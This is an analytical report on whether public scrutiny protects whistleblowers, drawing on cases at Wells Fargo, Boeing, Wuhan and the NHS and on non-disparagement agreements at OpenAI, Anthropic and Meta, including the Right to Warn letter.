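Most of these numbers come from listed companies, because an event study requires shares that trade daily. OpenAI's valuation changes when it sells shares to investors, perhaps months apart, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one dispute from that of other events. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to large listed companies that earn most of their money from advertising, so a dispute over one researcher would have to move the parent company's share price enough to stand out from its ordinary daily swings. Anthropic's planned listing would make it a better subject, although the share price of a newly listed company in a volatile industry would also be noisy.

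The ratio of seven and a half to one should therefore not be applied beyond cases like the original ones, in which firms deceived the people who finance them and a federal agency had stepped in. When a developer and a dismissed researcher disagree about the reason for the dismissal, often no agency has taken a position, and outsiders have to choose between two accounts. A developer that lied to investors about its revenue, or to customers about how well it protects their data, would be much closer to the original cases, and one could reasonably expect a severe penalty.

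The finding about research-intensive firms applies better to frontier AI developers. They spend heavily on research and own little that would keep its value if their best people left. They also depend on promises that aren't in any contract, such as that managers will listen when a researcher reports bad test results. If firms that depend more on their staff and on such promises lose more when their reputation suffers, frontier developers should have some of the largest losses, and those losses should come through difficulty hiring.

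That suggests a way to estimate L without a share price, by applying the logic of the event study to departures. The abnormal departure rate is the rate at which researchers leave after a scandal minus the rate at rival developers over the same period. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company employs 1,000 researchers and its yearly departure rate rises from 10% to 12% after a dismissal becomes public, while the rate at its rivals rises from 10% to 11%. The abnormal rate is one percentage point, or 10 people. If each costs $5 million to replace, the loss is $50 million. Recruits who turn down offers would add to the loss, as would any higher pay needed to win them back.

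The calculation would be hard to do well. There are only a handful of rivals, and when several have scandals in the same month, subtracting their departures removes part of the effect being measured. Some people who leave will join those rivals, which also changes the comparison group. Unsold equity delays departures, since a researcher who has decided to leave may wait for the next chance to sell shares. The companies hold the best data and have no reason to publish it. Still, even rough counts of who left, when and for which competitor would be better evidence about L at a frontier developer than any estimate borrowed from the accounting frauds of the 1990s.

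Staff have far more leverage over an AI developer than shoppers have over a maker of tinned tuna, so AI developers could well concede more often than the one in four companies in the boycott results. But the demands on AI developers can also do more harm to the business. A food company can change a supplier and sell the same product, while a developer that delays a model for further tests may fall permanently behind its competitors. Frontier developers would probably give way fairly readily on contracts, procedures and the treatment of individuals, where conceding does them little harm and their trading partners are the ones who care. They would probably resist more on the pace of development, because they have more to lose by conceding and the people most at risk have the least to withhold from them.

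## Other companies and governments under public scrutiny

Four cases show who gets compensation in the years after a scandal and whether an organisation's new rules survive once reporters have moved on, which share prices and surveys cannot show. They are Wells Fargo, Boeing, the Chinese authorities in Wuhan, and England's National Health Service. All four are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often publicity works. But in each case the complaints had become public and many people believed them, so p and q in the inequality were both high. If publicity protects critics, it should have protected them in these cases.

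### Wells Fargo and the sham accounts

For years, branch staff at the US bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for, to meet sales targets they could not otherwise reach. The Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure in 2013, but most of the public learned of it in September 2016, when the bank announced settlements with regulators and paid $185 million in fines. Some staff had complained long before. Julie Tishkoff, an administrative assistant, alleged in a 2011 lawsuit that she had reported forged customer signatures as early as November 2005 and that the bank had retaliated for four years. The bank settled with her in 2012, according to Fortune (2016). The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), later admitted in its *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review* that its examiners had linked complaints to the bank's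 sales incentives in 2010 and had not acted properly on them.

Claudia Ponce de Leon, a Wells Fargo branch manager in Pomona, California, reported in 2011 that bankers under her were opening accounts without customers' knowledge. The bank had promoted her ten times in a decade but dismissed her three weeks after she called its ethics line, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fighting order to rehire whistleblower*. Law Journal Newsletters (2018) quotes the bank's explanation that other staff had repeatedly complained about how she treated them. Bill Bado, a Wells Fargo banker in Pennsylvania, emailed human resources in September 2013 about instructions to open fake accounts. The bank dismissed him for lateness eight days later, according to CBS 58's *Wells Fargo Admits to Signs of Worker Retaliation*. Both dismissals came years before the national scandal, when managers had little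 reason to expect that anyone outside the bank would hear of them.

Wells Fargo's first response after September 2016 came that November, when Tim Sloan, its new chief executive, apologised to any employees who had suffered retaliation, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo Investigates Claims of Retaliation vs. Whistleblowers*. The bank then reviewed five years of calls to its ethics line, looking for callers who had given their names and lost their jobs within twelve months. In early 2017 Sloan reported that a few cases out of hundreds raised questions, and a spokeswoman confirmed that he meant signs of retaliation. That April Sloan told CNNMoney (2017) that the bank was still examining "a handful" of cases and would correct any errors.

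A handful out of hundreds may be an undercount, because only about 40% of callers had given their names. The search of hotline records missed anonymous callers whose managers had guessed who they were, and anyone who had complained only to a boss. The bank also looked into claims from former staff who contacted it or spoke to the press after the settlement, which would have caught some of these people. But the bank was still judging, with help from outsiders it had hired, how many of its own dismissals had been unlawful.

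Ponce de Leon got her first formal remedy from the government. In July 2017 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the labour agency that investigates many whistleblower complaints, found that her reports had contributed to her dismissal. The U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate SoCal whistleblower* reports that the agency ordered the bank to reinstate her, clear her personnel file and pay $577,500. The law required the bank to take her back immediately, even while it appealed. The bank refused, saying that the order was preliminary and that OSHA had not interviewed the bank's witnesses. At the time, the scandal was less than a year old and Sloan was soon to testify before the Senate. American Banker reported that large employers routinely refuse such orders, and quoted a lawyer from a firm that represented Wells Fargo, who doubted that anyone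 could enforce them.

The bank settled with her on confidential terms in January 2018, more than six years after the dismissal. Jason Zuckerman, a whistleblower lawyer who was not involved, suggested to American Banker that the bank feared a jury because jurors would already know about the scheme and want to punish retaliation against someone who had tried to stop it. If Zuckerman is right, publicity worked by raising S, the expected legal cost, because losing a lawsuit can be more expensive when the scandal is well known.

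In April 2017, OSHA made a much larger award to another manager in the Los Angeles area, ordering the bank to reinstate him and pay about $5.4 million over a 2010 dismissal unrelated to the sham accounts, according to Fortune's *Wells Fargo Has to Pay a WhistleBlower $5.4 Million* (2017). When Ponce de Leon settled, this manager had no settlement and had still received nothing. OSHA said he had been unable to find work in banking since his dismissal. MPR News' *Wells Fargo will fight OSHA order to pay whistleblower $5.4 million* (2017) reports that the bank had put negative information about other dismissed staff on forms that feed a national database of bank workers. Bado could not find work in the industry either and took a part-time job at a grocery store.

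The bank did make company-wide changes. It created an ethics office, wrote a new policy against retaliation, and arranged for outside lawyers to review some retaliation claims, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo bends to critics in its latest response to scandals*. A union-backed group replied that many employees had no confidence that anything had changed. The most important reform was the abolition of product sales goals for branch and call-centre bankers, which Wells Fargo's *Business Standards Report* describes. This removed much of the pressure that Ponce de Leon and Bado had complained about. Regulators' fines and orders also contributed to the reform, so publicity was not the only cause.

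Wells Fargo's treatment of people who raise other concerns improved less clearly. In 2019 the bank dismissed a senior manager in the Chicago area who had repeatedly reported suspected violations of financial laws to managers and the ethics line. It at first gave no reason, then cited a restructuring. OSHA found that the bank had treated other managers in the restructuring differently, and in September 2022 ordered it to pay more than $22 million, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor orders Wells Fargo to pay more than $22M*. *DOL Orders Wells Fargo to Pay $22M for Retaliation Against Whistleblower* (2022) reports that the bank disputed the finding and planned to appeal. In *Ex-Wells Fargo Exec Sues To Enforce DOL Retaliation Order*, Jarvis (2025) reports that a former senior official sued in May 2025 to enforce an order against the bank worth more than $20 million,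 possibly the same one.

Joe Bruno lost his job at Wells Fargo after objecting to what he called sham interviews of job candidates, and his case is still in dispute. The bank says an investigation confirmed that he had retaliated against a colleague who complained about him, and that he later sent threatening messages to other employees (Claims Journal, *Wells Fargo Whistleblower on Sham Interviews Wins Right to Sue*, 2025). In April 2026 the bank asked a California court to dismiss his suit or move it to Florida (Clough, *Wells Fargo Says DEI Whistleblower's Suit Belongs In Fla*, 2026). If the bank's account is right, it was justified in dismissing Bruno even though he was a critic, but its past makes that harder for outsiders to believe.

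### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off another 737 MAX in flight. After each event, journalists and lawmakers sought out staff who said they had warned about quality or safety. One of them was John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina plant, who said that managers had punished him for reporting defects. Boeing denied this. Barnett died in March 2024, before his legal case was resolved.

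An official review of Boeing offers better evidence than any single dispute. Congress ordered it in 2020, and a panel of outside experts carried it out from March 2023 to February 2024. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted over 250 interviews, according to *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Most of that work came before the door-plug failure, so the panel was largely assessing what five years of bad publicity, lawsuits and new law had achieved since the crashes.

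The expert panel paid special attention to more than 1,000 Boeing employees who check designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf. These employees must be able to tell their own employer that an aircraft does not comply. In 2021 Boeing separated the unit that manages them from the design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed a neutral adviser they could consult. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation.

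Boeing's reorganisation still left room for retaliation, because managers could affect employees' pay and their ranking for furloughs. Some engineers said they still answered to their old supervisors despite the new organisation chart. Others said they were reassigned without asking to be after they raised concerns about interference. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* mentions employees who missed an expected raise after bringing up safety problems. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

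A manager who punishes an employee by withholding a raise takes much less risk than one who dismisses them. A missed raise may have many innocent explanations, and newspapers are unlikely to report it, so both q and p are small. The panel did not count such cases and relied mainly on employee interviews, so we can't tell from its evidence whether managers had switched from dismissals to quieter penalties. But publicity should restrain the quieter penalties least, even at a company that reporters watch closely.

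Boeing's reporting system had a similar weakness. The company launched an anonymous channel called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Reports made to managers did not consistently reach the company's safety system, and the panel could not verify that anyone had resolved them. Some employees also hesitated to report safety concerns because the managers who decided their pay and promotion could investigate complaints from their own reporting chain.

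Boeing also lacked evidence that its efforts worked. When the panel asked for measurements of how well it had protected its certifying staff's independence, Boeing supplied none. In the shareholder documents the panel examined, product safety accounted for only about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus award. Employees in every kind of role doubted that the safety programme would last. The panel quoted the psychologist James Reason's warning that the dramatic conversions to safety a bad accident can produce are often short-lived.

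Seven weeks after the door-plug failure, when Boeing was back in the headlines, Koenig (2024) reported that the panel had found a "disconnect" between senior management and workers. The FAA soon cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from the panel's six months to 90 days, according to Senator Cantwell's office. By September 2024 the FAA had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was tracking their completion, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The new accident made officials act faster, but completing the recommendations does not necessarily convince engineers that it is safe to object.

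### Li Wenliang and others who spoke about Wuhan

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a chat group of his former medical school classmates about seven cases of what he believed was SARS, linked to a local seafood market. The disease was COVID-19. Police summoned Li, and on 3 January he signed a letter acknowledging that sharing the information was "illegal" (China Media Project, 2020).

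In early January, the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight "offenders" for spreading false information, according to Human Rights in China. Companies usually try to keep a punishment quiet, but publicizing a punishment could deter more people from speaking out, as long as the public believed a police account that it could not at first check.

By early February, with the city under lockdown, few people still believed that story. Li caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February. State media reported his death, then deleted the reports, and the hospital did not confirm it until hours later, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2020). Grief and anger spread across Chinese social media. The same day, the National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption agency, decided to send investigators to Wuhan, according to China Daily's *Probe finds reprimand of doctor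 inappropriate*.

The Commission announced on 19 March that the reprimand was improper and the police should revoke it. The police did so within hours and apologised to Li's family, according to Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020). Taiwan News reported that a deputy police chief received a demerit and the officer who reprimanded Li received an admonition. The police took 76 days to withdraw a punishment that had become a national scandal, while Wells Fargo took more than six years to settle with Ponce de Leon. A one-party state can correct an individual injustice quickly when its leaders want to, because nobody needs to appeal, negotiate or persuade a court.

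The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases* called the exoneration a startling admission of error by the Communist Party. But the admission was narrow, as the Commission described the police procedures as irregular and did not address why the police were punishing doctors for warning one another. In an accompanying interview, the Commission emphasised that Li was a Party member and accused "hostile forces" of presenting him as an opponent of the system. Beijing blamed provincial officials for the wider mishandling of the outbreak and removed several of them. The government honoured Li after his death but did not accept that people should be free to give warnings as he had.

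The people who went on reporting from Wuhan were punished much more severely. Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who had posted videos from the city, received a four-year prison sentence in December 2020, nine months after the police apologised to Li's family. Her case was well known abroad and foreign governments protested, but she served the full term. The authorities detained her again within months of her release in 2024. Fang Bin, a businessman who had filmed outside Wuhan's hospitals, served three years.

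These cases are only partly comparable with Li's. Li had warned a private group of colleagues, while Zhang openly criticised the government's handling of the outbreak. Li was also dead, so he could not give interviews or object to the official version of his views. Still, the contrast makes it hard to believe that the outcry over Li established any general protection for people who speak up.

### England's National Health Service

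The National Health Service (NHS) tried to make it safer for all its staff to raise concerns. Robert Francis, a barrister who had led inquiries into appalling care at a hospital in Mid Staffordshire, published the *Freedom to Speak Up* review in February 2015. Many staff had told him that they suffered bullying, isolation or the end of their careers after raising concerns. The review recommended that every NHS organisation appoint a guardian, someone outside a worker's line of management who would hear concerns and see that the organisation dealt with them, and that a national office support the guardians. It did not rule on individual cases. The government accepted the recommendations, and hospitals across England appointed guardians over the next few years.

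Staff took about 7,000 cases to the guardians in 2017–18 and more than 30,000 in 2023–24. Part of the rise came from having more guardians, and part may reflect more problems, but people rarely keep using a channel they think will get them dismissed.

Confidence has not risen in the same way. In the NHS's annual staff survey, roughly six in ten respondents said each year from 2021 to 2024 that they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. These questions are newer than the guardians, so they cannot be used to assess the reform's first years. In response to an older question, about seven in ten staff said in the late 2010s that they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice. That share rose briefly during the pandemic but was back to about the same level in 2024.

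Without the guardians, confidence might have fallen, since the health service was under severe strain for much of this period. The two newer answers still show that more people thought they could speak safely than thought anything would happen if they did. This fits the earlier prediction that reputational pressure protects critics better than it gets organisations to act on their warnings. The arrangement may not be permanent. In 2025 the government announced that it would close the national office, though hospitals would keep their guardians.

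### Whether the next critic benefits

The four organisations responded in different ways, and the table sets out what each did.

| Case | Statement | Written rules | Remedy for the person | Practice complained of | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Apology within months | New policy and hotline procedures | Slow; one famous case settled | Branch sales goals abolished | OSHA found retaliation again in 2019 |
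| Boeing | Retaliation "strictly prohibited" | Anonymous channel; certifying unit moved | None reported by the panel | Interference reduced, not ended | Staff doubted it would |
| Wuhan | Apology to Li's family | No general protection | Reprimand withdrawn after death | Punishment of others continued | For Li only |
| NHS | Review accepted | Guardians in every hospital trust | Old cases not reopened | Unclear | Guardians remain; confidence roughly flat |

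The cases of the two Wells Fargo managers come closest to a fair test of whether being well known helps a whistleblower. Both managers worked in southern California and had OSHA orders in their favour, which the bank was appealing against. The bank settled with the manager whom senators and journalists knew by name and whose complaint matched the scandal. But the other manager's award was more than nine times as large, which gave the bank a reason to keep fighting regardless of publicity. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

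The later cases suggest another reason. By the time the public heard of Ponce de Leon, the bank had already paid fines for the fraud she had reported, so people had good grounds to believe her. The Chicago manager alleged something else, which no scandal had confirmed. The credibility a critic gains from being proved right in public does not transfer easily to the next critic, even at the same company. The next critic may benefit from public distrust of the employer, but has to persuade people to pay attention again.

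However, these later cases leave out any manager who complained and kept their job because the new procedures worked, since such outcomes seldom make the news. When Wells Fargo abolished its sales goals, it also helped thousands of employees who never complained. The change probably helped them more than a better hotline would have, because they no longer had to choose between opening a sham account and missing a target.

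Publicity probably helps a famous whistleblower more than the next person who complains, and it helps the next person most when it changes the practice that caused the complaint. New reporting channels have a weaker record. They may make retaliation harder, as Boeing's reorganisation seems to have done, but the same managers still control pay and careers.

### The audiences that governments answer to

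Governments responded to bad publicity in these cases even though they have no customers to lose. The Wuhan police had to fear Beijing, whose leaders had to fear that public anger over one doctor would turn against the Party. Those leaders could easily escape blame by siding with the public against local officials. A chief executive can do something similar by blaming a branch manager. Wells Fargo employees complained that executives had at first blamed lower-level workers for the sham accounts.

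English patients can't easily switch to another health service, but their votes matter to ministers, who can impose a rule on every hospital at once. This is probably why the NHS created a national system of guardians while Wells Fargo fought its critics one at a time. But ministers can require hospitals to have guardians more easily than they can make ward managers welcome criticism, and voters have little way of checking whether managers do.

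Regulators can also have their own reputations to protect. The Boeing panel heard of cases in which FAA managers had agreed with Boeing to overrule the certifying staff without consulting them. Seven of the panel's 53 recommendations were for the FAA alone, and two more were for the FAA and Boeing together. An employee who reports a problem to such a regulator may be complaining partly about the regulator itself. Unlike the airlines or Boeing's shareholders, Congress could press both the FAA and Boeing at once.

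Customers had little influence on how the two companies treated their critics. Wells Fargo acted under pressure from regulators, senators, shareholders and perhaps the prospect of a jury trial. Boeing's airline customers have few other suppliers of large aircraft. Neither company seems to have worried much about staff leaving over the treatment of a colleague, and a dismissed bank worker with a bad entry in an industry database could not threaten to join a competitor.

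Well-known AI researchers have leverage because rival companies want to hire them, but contractors, junior policy analysts and others whom rivals are not trying to hire have much less. These people may well see things that the public ought to know.

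## Contracts that forbid former staff to criticise

Even researchers whom every rival wants to hire can lose much of their influence by promising never to criticise the company they are leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI got that promise from most departing staff by putting pay they had already earned at risk. It backed down within days of a journalist publishing the terms. Meta enforced a similar promise against a former executive in March 2025, the week her book went on sale, and has continued to do so despite bad publicity.

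### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

OpenAI staff received much of their pay as equity, and thought of the vested part much like salary they had already been paid. But OpenAI was a private company, so they could not sell this equity on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a *tender offer*, in which the company lets staff and former staff sell to investors.

When someone left, OpenAI sent them a general release, in which they gave up legal claims against the company, and an agreement with confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. According to the accompanying letter, they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, but in two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee who asked for another week to read them was told that the company required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that refusing could affect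 their equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

Piper (2024) reports in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that they could break it just by admitting that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

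A contract normally needs *consideration*, meaning that each side gives the other something. A company that wants a departing employee's silence usually pays extra for it. Departing OpenAI employees gave up the right to criticise the company in return for keeping equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

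OpenAI could also threaten to stop former staff from selling their equity. When one departing employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers that replaced the threat of cancellation with a warning of exclusion from future tender offers. Equity that its owner can never sell is worth very little, but OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken any back. The incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity gave OpenAI full discretion over who could sell and allowed it to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. An employee who argued with managers could therefore, in principle, lose years of past pay along with the job.

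Because the terms were secret, recruits could not consider them when choosing an employer, and many staff learned of them only when they were leaving. Outsiders who noticed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI could not tell whether those people were satisfied or barred by contract from criticising it.

These contracts lower p, the term in the inequality for the chance that mistreatment becomes public. Suppose 20 former employees know about some mistreatment and each has a 10% chance of talking about it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the threat to their equity cuts each person's chance to 1%, that falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Real colleagues influence one another, so the exact figures mean little. The arrangement is also fragile, because a single person who has not signed and is determined to talk can bring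 p back close to 1.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". Altman seemed to agree, but Kokotajlo said little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

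Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit papers. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, a reprint of a New York Times report. He later explained that he and his wife had decided his freedom to speak was worth more than the money, though at the time he was not sure what he wanted to say. OpenAI accepted his decision. Wikipedia's article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* reports that by May 2024 he had confirmed that he still had the equity.

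Kokotajlo's refusal to sign mattered because he could openly confirm the choice OpenAI had given him, which people who had signed could not do. A few others also refused, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring. But Vox found that most departing employees signed, as one would expect when refusing meant risking most of a family's savings for the right to speak later.

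### The reversal

Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024, days after two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When asked whether it was, the spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality".

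On 18 May Altman apologised. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and was already changing the papers. He said that he had not known about the provision and should have.

On 22 May Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents that contained the powers over equity. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign within 60 days or lose their units. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI now went much further than Altman's apology, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from clauses they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement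 provision was mutual".

The signatures do not prove what Altman knew, because a chief executive may sign a long legal document without reading all of it. Some former staff do not believe him. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit practices and his part in them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI corrected the contracts within a week, but some distrust remained a year later.

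Publicity probably explains most of OpenAI's change of course, though not all of it if Altman and Kwon are right that a repair was already under way. OpenAI staff were still pressing leavers to sign that spring, and the company had not announced the release of anyone before the first report. In response to that report, it apologised and gave an assurance about equity. It released former staff only when the documents were about to become public or already had, although it would have had little reason to wait if it had long planned to release them.

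The release did not cover mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the leaver. OpenAI could have freed these leavers while continuing to bind itself, even if it could argue that cancelling the clauses outright would take away protection the leavers had bargained for. Senior staff with good lawyers are the most likely to have negotiated a mutual clause, and they are also likely to know the most.

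It was also hard to check which former employees were free to criticise OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post written soon after the reversal, noted how few people had publicly confirmed their release. It borrowed an idea from internet companies, some of which used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret demand for customer data. If a demand came, a company could legally delete the statement, and observant customers would infer that one had arrived. Similarly, former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI can say so. If someone is asked and stays silent, that is evidence that they are not free, but only weak evidence, because many people dislike attention.

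The wording of OpenAI's assurances also mattered, because a company can change its intention not to enforce an agreement, whereas a release ends the obligation permanently. According to TIME, OpenAI told William Saunders, the safety researcher who had signed the papers in February 2024, that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. OpenAI also did not promise that critics could always sell their equity. It said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

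### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the second Vox report, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names, which Kokotajlo put down to fear of retaliation. OpenAI had by then apologised, rewritten its departure paperwork and promised to protect everyone's equity, but its own critics still did not feel safe.

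The letter contained four demands, which developers have met to very different degrees.

| Demand | Response | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism about risks, and no loss of vested equity for it | OpenAI and Anthropic dropped the terms from standard papers | Largely, at those two |
| A verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI pointed to an internal hotline and later published a reporting policy | In part |
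| A culture in which staff may raise risks openly, if they protect trade secrets | OpenAI praised "rigorous debate" | Hard to verify |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No known public commitment from a frontier developer | No |

OpenAI had mostly conceded the first demand before the letter came out. The second demand was for a *verifiably* anonymous way to report concerns, including to people outside the company. Verifiably anonymous means that employees can check for themselves that nobody will trace a report. A hotline run for the employer provides neither verifiable anonymity nor outside reporting unless it is designed to.

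The fourth demand is the most contentious, because it would protect people who break their confidentiality agreements. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who feared for colleagues' trust in safety staff, thought it would let people disclose whatever they judged important. He thought a right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough. Saunders, one of the signatories, tries to narrow this disagreement in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by distinguishing trade secrets, which are technical details that would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or facts about safety measures that give no competitive advantage. For example, a memo showing that managers skipped a promised safety test would be confidential but would not help a competitor build anything.

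That distinction answers part of Achiam's objection. It works less well when the warning is about the design of the model itself, since nobody could explain such a danger properly without describing the design. It also leaves employees to judge where the line falls, and they risk their careers if the company disagrees. The letter's signatories did accept that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A developer that wanted to limit public leaks could have taken this as an offer from staff to raise concerns first through a channel they trusted, if the company built one.

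One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and on 1 July 2024 a letter on their behalf asked its chair to act against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Federal rules forbid companies to impede people who want to report violations to the SEC. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) describes the accusation that OpenAI's contracts blocked employees from taking concerns about safety and accountability to federal regulators. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

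OpenAI had already given way on public criticism, an issue that had embarrassed it in front of its own staff. The complaint put a different kind of pressure on the company because it concerned private reports to the government and could lead to a penalty even if the press lost interest. It also brought in a powerful Republican senator, Grassley (2024), who had campaigned against restrictive agreements for more than a decade and wrote to Altman on 1 August that OpenAI's contracts might be stifling protected disclosures. The SEC seldom says whether it is investigating a company, so it is difficult to know how much the complaint achieved.

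### Anthropic's version

Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI and presented their company as the more careful one, also used non-disparagement terms. After critics online accused it of hiding them, co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity. This difference matters because a departing employee who turned down Anthropic's severance lost an extra payment, while one who refused to sign OpenAI's papers risked losing equity they had already earned. In both cases, the public could be misled because it would not know that a former employee had been paid not to criticise the company.

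McCandlish said that Anthropic had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements since 1 June because using them routinely conflicted with its mission. McCandlish also said that anyone who had already signed could disclose that, and that the company would not enforce the agreement against someone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic.

This promise has no exception for mutual clauses, but it is otherwise narrower than OpenAI's release because it leaves the old contracts in place and covers only safety concerns. A former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying, or how a manager treated people, would have to guess whether the company would count that as a safety concern. Many would ask a lawyer, who would probably advise them to keep quiet.

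Anthropic started work on changing its terms two weeks after the first Vox report about OpenAI. The timing suggests that a scandal at one developer can prompt a competitor to correct the same fault before anyone writes about it, although McCandlish did not give this as the reason. If so, counting only the companies that gave way after their *own* bad press understates the effect of publicity. The correction was not entirely voluntary, however, since Anthropic explained its old terms to the public only after critics had raised them.

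### Meta and the author of *Careless People*

Sarah Wynn-Williams joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2011 and became its director of global public policy. The company dismissed her in 2017. She then signed a severance agreement that paid her $780,000 and forbade her to disparage or criticise the company, according to CzechCrunch's *Šířila Facebook po světě, pak popsala temnou stránku Zuckerberga*. The agreement sent disputes to arbitration, a private hearing decided by someone other than a public judge.

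In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*. In it she alleges, among other things, that Facebook developed censorship tools in the hope of entering the Chinese market, and that a senior executive behaved inappropriately. Meta learned of the book shortly before it came out and asked for an emergency ruling. Fortune (2025) reported that on 12 March, with the book already on sale, an arbitrator in Chicago barred her from promoting it while the case continued. The arbitrator also ordered her to stop disparaging Meta and to stop any further publication or distribution that she controlled. The order did not bind her publisher, which went on selling the book.

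The press was already watching when Meta made its choice, so the public was certain to find out. The reaction was about as bad as the company could have feared. The memoir reached number one, and the order itself became a news story, according to The Next Web's *Sarah Wynn-Williams sues Meta over efforts to keep her quiet* (2026). Meta did not back down, even after Wynn-Williams testified before Congress in April 2025.

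More than a year later, at the 2026 Hay Festival in Wales, she sat silently on stage while two other guests discussed her book. She faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for each breach of the order, and the organisers took the book off sale during the event in case sales counted as promotion, according to TechRadar's *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"* (2026). One of the guests, the law professor Tim Wu, called it "private censorship". Her lawyers say the order has also made it practically impossible for her to find other work.

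Meta's strongest argument is that Wynn-Williams accepted both the ban on criticism and private arbitration in return for a large sum. Unlike the staff who left OpenAI, she received new money for her silence, and she kept the money. A company that has paid for a promise can reasonably object when the other party breaks it.

After the ruling, Meta's spokesman also said that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published", and that the former employee who wrote it had hidden the project and avoided normal fact-checking, according to Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book*. Many former colleagues have publicly disputed her account. But the arbitrator's order did not address the book's claims, as her publisher pointed out. Truth is normally a defence to defamation, but a non-disparagement clause can forbid even true statements, so the order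 is no evidence that the book is wrong. The order also stops her from answering Meta's denials, so readers have less information for deciding whom to believe.

Meta says that it is not silencing anyone, because the order came from an arbitrator (International Business Times' *Meta Legal Threat Forces Facebook Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams into Silence*). The arbitrator did issue the order, but at Meta's request, and Meta is free to stop demanding that Wynn-Williams obey it.

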